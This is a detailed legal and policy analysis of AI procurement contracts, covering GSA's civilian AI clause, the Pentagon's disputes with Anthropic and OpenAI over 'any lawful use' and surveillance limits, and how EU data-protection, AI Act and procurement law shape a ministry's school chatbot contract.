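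A supplier must still, on request, hand over documents and testing methods tied to the unbiased AI principles, although the clause no longer lists those principles. The government also keeps its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Will that she supports testing for bias but does not know what that phrase means. She worries that officials could use it to reject a company whose model produces content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology sees a similar risk in the new wording on objectivity, but thinks it is smaller than in the earlier drafts.

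That assessment seems fair, because a contracting officer would have a hard time proving that a supplier's efforts to make a model objective were unreasonable, and a court would probably require more evidence than one embarrassing answer. The presidential order remains in force, so an agency could still add the full principles to an individual order.

### Reporting, suspension and termination

Under the March draft, a supplier or its AI provider had 72 hours to report a confirmed or suspected security incident to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and to the contracting officer. It had to send daily updates until it had resolved the incident, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. If these duties conflicted with FedRAMP, the government's security approval programme for cloud services, the FedRAMP procedures applied.

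The final clause gives suppliers 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause. This covers more than hacking. For example, a supplier that discovered it had trained a model on an agency's prompts would probably have to report it. A separate seven-day deadline, which was already in the March draft, applies when a change to the model materially increases bias, weakens its safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. Developers update models often, and a reseller may notice such a change only after its customers do.

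The March draft made the supplier liable for reasonable "decommissioning costs" if an agency terminated the contract for cause over a breach of the unbiased AI principles. These are the costs of taking a model out of service, such as disconnecting it from other software and moving the data, and the draft did not cap them. It also did not provide for written notice or time to fix the breach, although the presidential order called for giving the supplier a chance to fix it before having to pay.

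According to Crowell & Moring, the June draft included the cap and required written notice and an opportunity to cure before termination for cause. Will gives the final cap as 25 percent of the affected order but does not mention a cure period, so a supplier should check that its own contract includes one.

GSA limited the cost of termination but made suspension easier. Both drafts let the government stop using a model until the supplier had dealt with performance problems. The final clause lets it suspend use "at any time". If a supplier charges by the token and has no minimum order, a suspension could reduce its income as much as a termination would, and the agency would not need to prove a breach.

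### A small firm between the agency and the developer

A contractor that builds and runs its own model can accept these duties fairly easily, but many contractors do neither. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, noted that the June requirements would apply to the entire supply chain, including companies that have no contract with the government. Pullin and colleagues also pointed out the burden of policing these companies.

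Suppose a firm of ten people sells agencies a tool that summarises letters from the public. The tool sends each letter to a developer's model, for which the firm pays $20,000 a year under standard online terms. Those terms are invented here, but of a familiar sort:

- The developer keeps prompts for 30 days, and its staff may read any that a filter flags.
- It can withdraw a model on two weeks' notice.
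- It tells customers about security incidents "without undue delay".
- Its liability stops at one year's fees.

An agency orders the tool for $200,000, with the March draft in the contract. The firm can meet several duties alone. It can disclose which AI it uses, let the agency export its summaries and report incidents on its own servers. Other duties depend on the developer:

| Duty in the March draft | Why the firm could not pass it on |
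|---|---|
| Restrict and log human access to data, with logs the government can see | The developer's staff may read flagged letters, and the firm has no right to their access logs |
| Delete all government data and backups at the end, and certify it | The firm can delete its own copies but cannot verify the developer's |
| Report incidents within 72 hours of discovery | The developer may discover a breach on Monday and tell the firm on Friday |
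| Never refuse a task because of a developer's policy | The developer controls the refusals |
| Make efforts to keep the model neutral | The firm can change its instructions to the model, but not the training |

The duty to give notice of new models would have been easier to meet. The firm only had to use "reasonable effort" to give the agency 30 days with a major new version before the developer withdrew the old one. If the developer allowed just two weeks, the firm could argue that it had done what it could. Most of the duties in the table lack that qualification, and the draft made the firm responsible for its provider's compliance.

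The clause overrides commercial terms in the contract between the agency and the firm, but that would not have helped the firm, because the developer has signed only its own online terms and can go on following them. Sheppard Mullin warned contractors that they would need to renegotiate with their AI providers, but a ten-person firm spending $20,000 a year has little bargaining power. In the second round of comments, ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) argued on behalf of small companies. PSC also feared that compliance costs would fall disproportionately on some businesses.

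The firm could instead have asked the agency for different terms. For a particular order, the March draft let the two sides revise the provisions on data, licences, privacy and model changes, but not those on incident reporting, foreign AI or unbiased answers.

The final clause helps some firms more than others. GSA largely adopted Nvidia's argument that duties should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", so a subcontractor now means a company that supplies something for the contract and also processes, transmits or handles government data. The developer in the example receives every letter, so it counts as a subcontractor, and the firm must still get it to accept the clause.

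If the firm instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the model's developer never handles a letter, so the firm has no data duties to pass on to it. The firm would still have to consider the foreign-control terms, which could rule out a Chinese model. A ten-person firm may also lack the equipment and skills to run a model. Its other choice is to buy access on terms that already match the clause, either through a cloud company or on a special government plan.

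The clause also requires a contractor to use "best efforts" to conduct due diligence on its subcontractors. Will describes this as stricter than the June draft's plain duty of due diligence. A lawyer for the small firm could argue the opposite, since a duty to try one's best to investigate a supplier may be easier to meet than a duty to do it. Either way, the firm must be able to document its diligence, so it should keep a record of its questions to the developer and the answers.

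The cap makes the largest difference to the firm. Suppose the agency terminates for cause over a breach of the unbiased AI principles and spends a reasonable $120,000 on removing the tool. The firm would have owed all of that under the March draft, but it owes at most $50,000, a quarter of the order, under the final clause. If the developer was at fault under its own terms, the firm might recover up to $20,000 from it. The firm would then lose $30,000, still more than it pays for the model in a year, instead of the $100,000 it would have lost under the draft.

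### Which contracts have the clause?

GSA contracting officers must use the clause in new AI purchases under solicitations issued from 19 October, and could use it earlier. The law firm Alston & Bird lists the government-wide contracts for which GSA intended the clause, including the price lists and OASIS+, a large contract vehicle for professional services.

A contracting officer may add the clause to an existing contract, but Koses's memorandum requires "appropriate consideration", meaning the supplier should get something of value in return. GSA planned to add the clause to its price-list contracts on 6 November through a bulk update called Refresh 34. The update would cover long-running agreements, such as the one Carahsoft has held since 2018.

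Bradley, writing about the March draft, described a 60-day period for vendors to decide whether to accept such an update. It advised them to ask for changes before accepting, because they would probably lose the chance afterwards. If GSA kept its November date and the same 60-day period, vendors have until 5 January 2027. In the meantime, two agencies using the same model may have different rights over their data, depending on when each agency's supplier signed.

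Industry opposition has softened but remains. Palantir had wanted GSA to withdraw the rule and did not comment to Will on the final version. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a group of technology companies, acknowledged many improvements but said several terms could still discourage companies from selling to the government.

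## Who decides which uses are lawful in a defence contract?

A contract for an AI model can forbid specific uses, even if the law permits them. Or it can allow any lawful use, as GSA's first draft clause for civilian contracts did, and so override the developer's usage policy. When the parties disagree about a specific ban, they argue over wording they negotiated, but under an any-lawful-use term they argue over the law itself, which the government's own lawyers usually interpret first.

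The Pentagon's July 2025 prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI led to a public dispute over who decides which uses are lawful. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to brief officials on their models, forecast the risks of future ones and take part in simulated crises. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats.

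### Anthropic's two limits

By February 2026 the military was using Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.) Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Pentagon contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

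That could mean that the contracts banned these uses, or only that nobody had ordered them. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) is confident that the 2025 agreement contained express bans, though he relies partly on private sources. He also reports that Anthropic had not objected to any actual operation, and that no official had complained that Claude had refused a proper request. If so, the two sides were arguing about future uses.

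The argument began with a change in the Pentagon's standard terms. On 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) that gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. It also required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads those words as covering a developer's technical safeguards as well as its contract terms. Defense One (2026) explained that AI would have to meet only the legal standard that applies to military force in general.

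Amodei had different reasons for his two objections. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work, but argued that AI could assemble scattered records into a full picture of any American's life, and that the law had not caught up with this. He thought fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, might one day prove critical to national defence, but he objected to them mainly because he considered current models too unreliable to run them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on this problem, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

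The Pentagon held that defence software must be available for all lawful purposes, without constraints from the supplier, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. It took this position because it feared that a developer might decide an operation broke the contract and switch off a model that planners depended on while troops were in danger. The fear was greater because the Pentagon had relied on a single model, a choice its technology chief, Emil Michael, later called a mistake.

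The fullest official statement of these reasons is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, after the talks had failed. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, or prevent its use. It also makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use, through a chain of command that ends with an elected president.

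The negotiators disagreed over only a few words. According to Mowshowitz, the Pentagon offered to keep human oversight of the AI and the ability to override or disable it, but wanted to add "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers saw this as a loophole, since the Pentagon could decide that oversight was not appropriate. Late in the talks, Anthropic offered to allow work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the main statute on intelligence wiretaps, if it did not have to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. The Pentagon was ready to drop most uses of "as appropriate" but insisted on that analysis, which on this account made purchased data a bigger obstacle than weapons.

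The Pentagon had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, to label it a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to force it to drop the limits. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, because the Pentagon would be treating Claude as a danger in one and as essential in the other. On 26 February he refused the Pentagon's terms, though O'Brien (2026) reported that the company was not walking away from the talks. After the deadline passed the next day, the government moved to ban Anthropic's products, which led to lawsuits, and OpenAI signed its own agreement.

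### What did OpenAI agree to?

After negotiating for about three days, OpenAI published extracts on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and added new language on 2 March after a public backlash. Tillipman noted at the time that OpenAI had not identified the type of contract. The documents that The Intercept obtained help to identify it, because they show the classified-network terms as an update to the July 2025 prototype deal, which was an "other transaction" agreement. The statute that normally governs disputes with federal contractors therefore does not apply.

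OpenAI describes three "red lines", but the published clauses are narrower than its summary of them:

| OpenAI's red line | Published contract wording, in short | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with listed laws. Since March, no intentional domestic surveillance either | The listed laws, and the meaning of "surveillance" and "intentionally" |
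| No directing of autonomous weapons | The model will not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Whether any such rule requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | The model will not take over decisions that need human approval under the same rules | Whether any such rule requires human approval |

The weapons clause adds little to existing rules. In a July 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main policy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A ban that applies only where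 some rule requires human control may therefore cover very few weapons.

The clause on automated decisions also depends on existing law or policy. Suppose an agency wanted a model to score people's loyalty and deny security passes to those with low scores. OpenAI gives "social credit" systems as an example of what it will not support, but the published clause would prohibit this system only if a law or policy already required a human to approve each denial.

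OpenAI also relies on how it delivers the model. The agreement covers cloud deployment only, so the Pentagon does not get a copy to install on edge devices, such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need such a copy. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* disputes this, because a drone could receive targeting decisions from a distant server with no human in between. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and treats the software that selects targets as part of the weapon system. Cloud delivery does let OpenAI keep running and updating its filters, which it could not easily do for a copy inside a drone.

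OpenAI's engineers and safety researchers with security clearances provide another check. The contract update of 27 February allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including military commands. They might well notice misuse, but no published term lets them stop it. Tillipman quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling employees: "You do not get to make operational decisions." The update's "System Oversight" section might explain their role, but the government redacted all of it.

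There is also disagreement about the filters themselves. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports on a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon removed it, though even this account means the Pentagon asked for a model that would seldom refuse. The Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. The equivalent passage in the 27 February update is redacted, so the public cannot check.

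OpenAI's filters are its best protection against misuse, but the June presidential memorandum makes them the protection that the government has most reason to remove. The memorandum orders agencies to make sure no company can prevent the use of a military AI system, which a filter does when it blocks a lawful request. It also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

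OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke it, "as with any contract". Termination is a weak remedy for secret misuse. If an office searched Americans' records in March and OpenAI found out in June, termination would prevent later searches with its model, but the office would still have the results. Every legitimate user would also lose access to the model, and OpenAI would lose the income. OpenAI would also have to discover the breach before it could consider terminating. *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said "the whole game" was building safe infrastructure and having oversight of how the military used it.

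### Would the wording stop a search of purchased data?

Amodei's main example shows how much wording matters. Data brokers sell records of people's movements and web browsing, and the government can buy them without a warrant. Suppose the Pentagon buys a year of location records for every phone in a city of 500,000 people, then asks a model to list the owners who attended two protests against a military base.

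US law probably does not forbid this. In a CBS interview quoted by The Decoder, Amodei said that such analysis "actually isn't illegal" and had simply not been useful before AI. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous writers who consulted an expert in national security law, reached much the same conclusion. It found one main enforceable exception, for certain phone-location data, based on the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Carpenter v. United States*. But that case concerned records that investigators had obtained from phone companies by court order, and government lawyers have argued that it does not cover commercially available data.

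In the past, the cost of analysis protected people more than the law did. An agency could buy millions of records but could not pay enough analysts to read them. A model can read them all and connect a person's visits, messages and friends. Warren writes in her letter that the Pentagon regularly buys vast commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data.

An any-lawful-use term, on its own, would permit the protest search. A ban on mass domestic surveillance would probably forbid it, but only if the contract defined that phrase, which has no standard meaning in American law. Without a definition, government lawyers could argue that the government was analysing records, not watching anyone. In the last days of the talks, Anthropic asked to explicitly exclude the analysis of bulk third-party data, which would have removed most of that doubt.

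OpenAI's February wording would probably have allowed the search. It banned only "unconstrained" monitoring and tied even that ban to existing laws, which permit the purchase. Astral Codex Ten analysed that wording and found nothing to prevent such a use.

The March amendment is much better. It records the Pentagon's understanding that the agreement prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including through the purchase or use of commercial personal data. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use its services without a new agreement. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the language would go beyond current law if applied in good faith.

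Carson then tried to defeat it by playing an "evil" Pentagon lawyer. He would argue that "surveillance" has the technical meaning it has in FISA, which the clause mentions, and that FISA is about intercepting communications, so searching a purchased database would not count. He would add that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply following someone over time, so a single database query is neither. On that reading, following one protester for a month would break the agreement, but a single search through half a million people's records would not.

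His argument about "surveillance" looks weak. FISA defines the longer term "electronic surveillance", and the amendment expressly mentions commercially acquired data. A court would hesitate to adopt a reading that gave those words no effect. The argument about one-off searches is harder to answer, because the amendment defines neither "tracking" nor "monitoring".

Tillipman identifies another gap in the word "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks the model to find foreign agents near the base, and its answer includes a list of local protesters. The Pentagon could call the list an accidental by-product of a lawful task. A tighter clause would cover foreseeable by-products, or require the analyst to report and delete them.

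Even a well-written clause helps only if someone applies it. The Pentagon would be the first to decide whether the protest search counted as "surveillance", and the search would probably be secret. The protesters would struggle to enforce the agreement because they are not parties to it. OpenAI could object if it found out, but the analyst would already have the list.

### What if the law changes after signature?

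A named ban stays in place when the law changes. If Congress expressly allowed the protest search, a supplier with a clear ban could still hold the Pentagon to it until both sides agreed to amend the contract. Under an any-lawful-use term, the permitted uses expand or shrink with the law. If Congress instead required a warrant for purchased data, the search would become unlawful and the contract would stop permitting it.

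OpenAI says its agreement fixes the rules as they stood at signature, which would put the agreement between the two. But only the clause on testing autonomous systems cites a dated rule, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. The sentence before it, on human control, refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date, and the opening permission for "all lawful purposes" is also undated. The expert consulted by Astral Codex Ten was very sceptical that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed.

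The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the weapons directive, and requires a review every year. If a new version dropped both the testing rules and the requirement for human judgment, OpenAI could argue that the 2023 testing rules still applied, because the contract names them by date. It would have a much weaker argument that the human judgment requirement still applied, because "Department policy" most naturally means the policy in force when the Pentagon uses the system. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress, so it controls part of the contract's meaning.

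### Should a supplier have a say?

The Pentagon has a good argument based on democratic accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress, and commanders answer to them for unlawful orders. A software executive has no such accountability and usually lacks the secret information needed to judge an operation. If five suppliers each imposed their own ethics, a commander using all five tools would have to follow five sets of private rules. Amodei himself accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of military AI, told The Intercept that she was worried about companies making decisions in warfare that are the state's responsibility.

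Anthropic wanted to decline two kinds of work, not to approve operations. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that limits on use are extremely common in technology contracts. A buyer that dislikes the limits can find another supplier, as the Pentagon did. The fear of a sudden shutdown is more serious, but a contract can address it by requiring the supplier to give notice and help with the transition. Amodei had offered to keep Claude available on Anthropic's proposed terms for as long as the Pentagon needed to switch providers.

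A reference to existing law also adds no new limit on the government. Like any compliance clause, it only makes a breach of the law a breach of contract as well. It does not restrict conduct, such as the protest search, that is lawful only because Congress has not yet considered what AI makes possible.

Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, replied that critics cannot distrust the government's reading of laws and contracts and also believe that Anthropic's bans would have held. She is partly right. A government acting in bad faith could ignore a ban as well as a reference to "applicable law", and it could exploit vague terms in a ban. The legal website Just Security notes that the phrase "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. A ban on all such weapons might even cover automatic missile defences on ships, which few people want to remove. But most disputes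 involve officials who want to follow the rules and prefer a convenient reading, and a precise ban leaves them fewer such readings than a reference to "applicable law" does.

The democratic argument is strongest for operations abroad, where commanders need to act quickly and a supplier knows little. It is weaker for secret surveillance at home, because voters cannot punish a government for a programme they have never heard of, and the people under surveillance may include its political opponents. On autonomous weapons, Astral Codex Ten adds that soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, such as an order to fire on protesters, and that a fully robotic force would remove this check.

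### Policy made one contract at a time

Most of Anthropic's competitors accepted the Pentagon's standard. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the start-up Reflection. Warren's list also includes Oracle. She wrote in her letter that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the terms except that they allowed "lawful operational use". She asked Hegseth for the full text of the agreements, and whether any company had received an offer that Anthropic had not.

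The Intercept found no "System Oversight" section in the documents released for Google and xAI. This does not prove that their terms are weaker, because the outlet was still waiting for their classified-network agreements. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every developer, but the public does not know whether any accepted.

Competition makes it hard for one developer to hold out alone. Altman told his staff that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." The Decoder argued that a joint refusal by the leading developers would have left the Pentagon much less room. But according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI believed that antitrust law prevented it from consulting Anthropic about terms, so the two companies negotiated with the Pentagon separately.

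Tillipman therefore considers contracts a poor place to make such policy. If one contract forbids a task, the Pentagon can move the task to another supplier's model. The parties can also change a contract without a public debate. In March the public learned of new limits on military surveillance when Altman posted an internal memo on X. Even when a contractor wins a dispute with the government, the remedy is usually money, paid months or years after the contested use. Chatham House makes a similar complaint about AI governance generally, and contrasts it with aviation and nuclear technology, where binding treaties set many of the rules.

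Contracts can set limits faster than statutes can. OpenAI amended its agreement to address purchased data three days after signing it, while Congress has debated such purchases for years without banning them. A supplier that waits for a statute may have no limit in the meantime.

The president can also set rules for every agency, as Trump did in June. His memorandum forbids the use of AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Small Wars Journal counted this among the clearest commitments to civil liberties in any US document on AI policy, but described its means of enforcement as weak. The memorandum also does not prohibit the search in Amodei's example, because officials have authorised it and no law forbids it. A statute requiring a warrant for purchased data would cover that search whichever company supplied the model.

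## Which laws bind an AI contract in an EU country, and how do its clauses secure compliance?

Several layers of law apply to a public buyer's AI contract in an EU country, whatever the parties write, while the Pentagon and its suppliers were arguing about uses that American law leaves open. The EU buyer's contract still has to make the supplier do its part to comply and give the buyer a way to check that it has.

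In a hypothetical case, an education ministry wants a chatbot for its secondary schools. A local software company offers one, built on an American developer's model, for €60,000 a year over four years. The chatbot will explain homework and help pupils practise languages, and the ministry hopes it will later mark essays too.

### When a national rule conflicts with EU law

The EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and the AI Act are regulations, so they apply to the ministry directly. The procurement rules are in a directive, which each country has to turn into its own statute. Officials so normally work from their national procurement act, and the primacy of EU law matters when that act departs from the directive.

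If the national act lets ministries buy "digital teaching aids" worth up to €500,000 without a competition, far above the EU limit, the ministry cannot rely on it. In *Fratelli Costanzo* (1989), a dispute over a stadium renovation contract in Milan, the EU's Court of Justice held that public authorities have the same duty as courts to disregard a national rule that conflicts with a clear provision of a directive. The official running the purchase must therefore apply the EU limit without waiting for a judge. That is easy here because the national act allows a direct award but does not require one. It would be much harder for an official whose national statute required something that EU law forbids.

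The EU treaties leave the content of teaching and the organisation of schools to the member states. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) acknowledge this, but state that the AI Act's risk categories have the same effect throughout the EU. The ministry may ban chatbots from classrooms, but it may not declare a marking tool low-risk because its own education law treats marking as routine.

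### Does a free chatbot need a competition?

In 2026 and 2027, a central government body must normally hold an EU-wide competition for goods and most services worth €140,000 or more before VAT. The ministry's contract costs €60,000 a year but counts as €240,000, because the limit applies to the total value over the whole contract, including renewals. The ministry may not split the purchase into four one-year contracts to stay under the limit. Below the limit, national rules apply, along with general duties of openness and equal treatment if foreign companies are likely to be interested.

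A free offer may fall outside the directive, which covers only contracts "for pecuniary interest", in which the buyer gives something of value in return. In *Tax-Fin-Lex* (2020), Slovenia's interior ministry invited bids for access to a legal database, and one bidder offered a price of zero. The Court of Justice held that a contract with no payment of any kind falls outside the definition, and that the supplier's hope of gaining a useful reference is too uncertain to count as payment. But the ministry could not reject the bid for that reason alone. It had to ask the bidder to explain the price, as with any suspiciously low bid.

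The directive therefore wouldn't require an education ministry to hold a competition before accepting a genuinely free year of a chatbot, but few offers are that simple. If the ministry lets the supplier train models on pupils' essays, a competitor could argue that the essays are the payment. If the free year comes with an option to continue for €200,000, that sum counts towards the contract's value from the start. Judging by the American OneGov deals, a nominal price can end quickly. The AI Act still applies to a free chatbot, because the definition of a provider, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, covers systems supplied "for payment or free of charge".

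Pilots create a similar risk. Suppose the software company tests its chatbot in 20 schools for free, and the ministry then invites bids. As under British procurement law, the ministry has to neutralise the company's head start and may exclude it only as a last resort. The ministry should give other bidders the relevant findings from the pilot and enough time to use them. The specification may not simply name the company's product.

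The ministry also cannot use teachers' familiarity with the chatbot as a reason to skip the competition. A buyer may negotiate with a single supplier if only that supplier can do the work, but not if the buyer created that situation itself. In January 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a Czech case that a buyer cannot rely on exclusive rights when it is responsible for the lack of alternatives. The Czech tax administration had awarded maintenance of its tax software to IBM without a competition because IBM held the copyright. The ministry should therefore ask for exportable data and open formats before the pilot starts.

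### What must the contract say about pupils' data?

Under the GDPR, whoever decides why and how to use personal data is the controller. Here that is the ministry, or the schools if they make those decisions. The software company is a processor because it handles the data on the controller's behalf, and the American developer is a sub-processor.

The GDPR sets the minimum content of the contract between controller and processor. The software company must use the data only on the ministry's documented instructions, keep it confidential and secure, help the ministry answer pupils' requests to see or erase their data, and submit to audits. When the service ends, it must delete or return the data, as the ministry chooses. The company needs the ministry's authorisation to bring in the developer, and must impose the same data protection duties on the developer by contract. If the developer breaches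 those duties, the company remains liable to the ministry.

For personal data, EU law already requires the flow-down that GSA had to write into its American clause. A small company may have just as much trouble getting a large developer to accept it. The usual dispute is over reuse. A developer that keeps prompts to improve its own models decides for itself how to use them, so it becomes a controller for that purpose and needs its own legal basis. The ministry would also need a legal basis for handing over children's conversations. The simplest solution is for the contract to ban training on the data.

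The ministry must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Processing the data of many thousands of children with a new technology almost certainly meets that threshold. The assessment describes the processing, examines whether it is necessary and sets out measures against the risks. If a high risk remains despite those measures, the ministry has to consult the data protection authority before processing starts. The ministry should do the assessment before inviting bids. If it finds that pupils will tell the chatbot about illness or trouble at home, the ministry may want every conversation deleted after 30 days, and bidders need to know that when they set their prices.

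Transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area need a separate legal ground. The ministry can rely on a European Commission decision that the receiving country protects data adequately, or on safeguards such as the Commission's standard data protection clauses. Access by a support engineer in California counts as a transfer, even if the servers are in Frankfurt. The Court of Justice struck down the first two EU arrangements for data sent to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, and the Commission adopted a third in 2023. A well-drafted contract names another legal ground to use if the third is struck down as well.

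### When does the chatbot become high-risk?

The AI Act divides duties along the supply chain. As the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the American developer must document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The software company is the provider of the chatbot, and the ministry is its deployer.

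The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and their starting date moved in 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the AI Act, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. The dates for the school chatbot are now these:

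| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, including on inferring pupils' emotions, and the duty to support staff in learning about AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as making clear to pupils that they are talking to a machine |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material; older systems must mark AI-generated content |
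| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for education uses |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems for public authorities that were already on the market |

The Omnibus also weakened the AI literacy duty. The ministry must take measures to support its staff's knowledge of AI, but does not have to guarantee that any teacher reaches a particular level. If the chatbot can produce pictures, the new image bans require the provider to have reasonable safeguards against sexual images that users could foreseeably and repeatedly produce. A ministry that uses the chatbot for ordinary lessons does not break the bans even if those safeguards prove inadequate.

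Whether the chatbot is high-risk depends on what the provider intends it for. The AI Act lists the education uses that count: admitting pupils or assigning them to courses, evaluating what they have learned, assessing which level of education suits them, and watching for cheating in tests. The draft guidelines separate feedback that helps a pupil learn from assessment that counts towards a grade:

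| What the chatbot does | Status under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Explains homework and adjusts the difficulty to the pupil | Not high-risk |
| Corrects pronunciation, with results that only the pupil uses | Not high-risk |
| Writes end-of-unit reports that teachers use to decide final grades | High-risk |
| Proposes marks for essays that count towards the final grade | High-risk |
| Assigns pupils to an advanced course | High-risk |
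| Checks a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording | Exempt, because it improves work that a person has finished |
| Averages marks that teachers have already given | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Infers from pupils' faces whether they are bored | Banned, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons |

The ministry's plan to add essay marking would therefore make the chatbot high-risk. Having a teacher approve every mark would not change this, because human oversight is required of high-risk systems and does not affect their classification. Splitting the chatbot into feedback and marking modules would not change it either, since the European Commission would assess them together if their joint output influenced the grade. The exemptions also exclude any system that profiles pupils, for example by predicting their academic progress from personal data.

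A general chatbot can be high-risk even without a special grading feature. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider that presents its system as useful for almost everything, and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, will be treated as intending those uses. Excluding grading in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that many providers advertise general-purpose AI for recruitment and public-sector decisions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

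### How a ministry can become the provider

If the software company excludes marking as a use in all its documents but the ministry tells teachers to use the chatbot for it, the ministry has changed the system's purpose and takes over the provider's duties. The ministry would then need a risk management system, full technical documentation and a formal assessment that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Few education ministries could produce these for software they did not write.

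The Omnibus requires the original provider to help in such cases by supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. But that duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The company in the example has probably done that, so the ministry would have all the duties without any right to help. The ministry should either name marking as an intended use in the contract from the beginning or have the function switched off.

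A ministry that puts its own name on a high-risk system also becomes its provider, although the European Commission notes that in this case the parties can allocate the duties differently by contract. A ministry that wants its own branding on the system should settle this before it signs.

If the ministry remains a deployer, its high-risk duties are lighter but still considerable. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell pupils that the system helps to make decisions about them. As a public body, it must also register its use of the system and assess the effect on fundamental rights. The Omnibus lets it reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment in the fundamental rights assessment.

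The ministry may also want to know whether the chatbot gives lower marks to pupils who have dyslexia or belong to ethnic minorities. To check, it would need data on health or ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The Omnibus allows deployers as well as providers to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if strictly necessary and if other data, including artificial data, would not work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

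The transitional rules could postpone all these high-risk duties further. If the company first sells its marking tool in March 2027, the tool is already on the market when the duties begin that December. The company then has until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the design. This applies even if a ministry buys the same version in 2028, because the date of the first sale counts. Replacing the underlying model might well be a significant change, and AI developers often withdraw old models, so a chatbot may lose the extra time much sooner than other software. A contract can avoid this uncertainty by requiring compliance from 2 December 2027 in every case.

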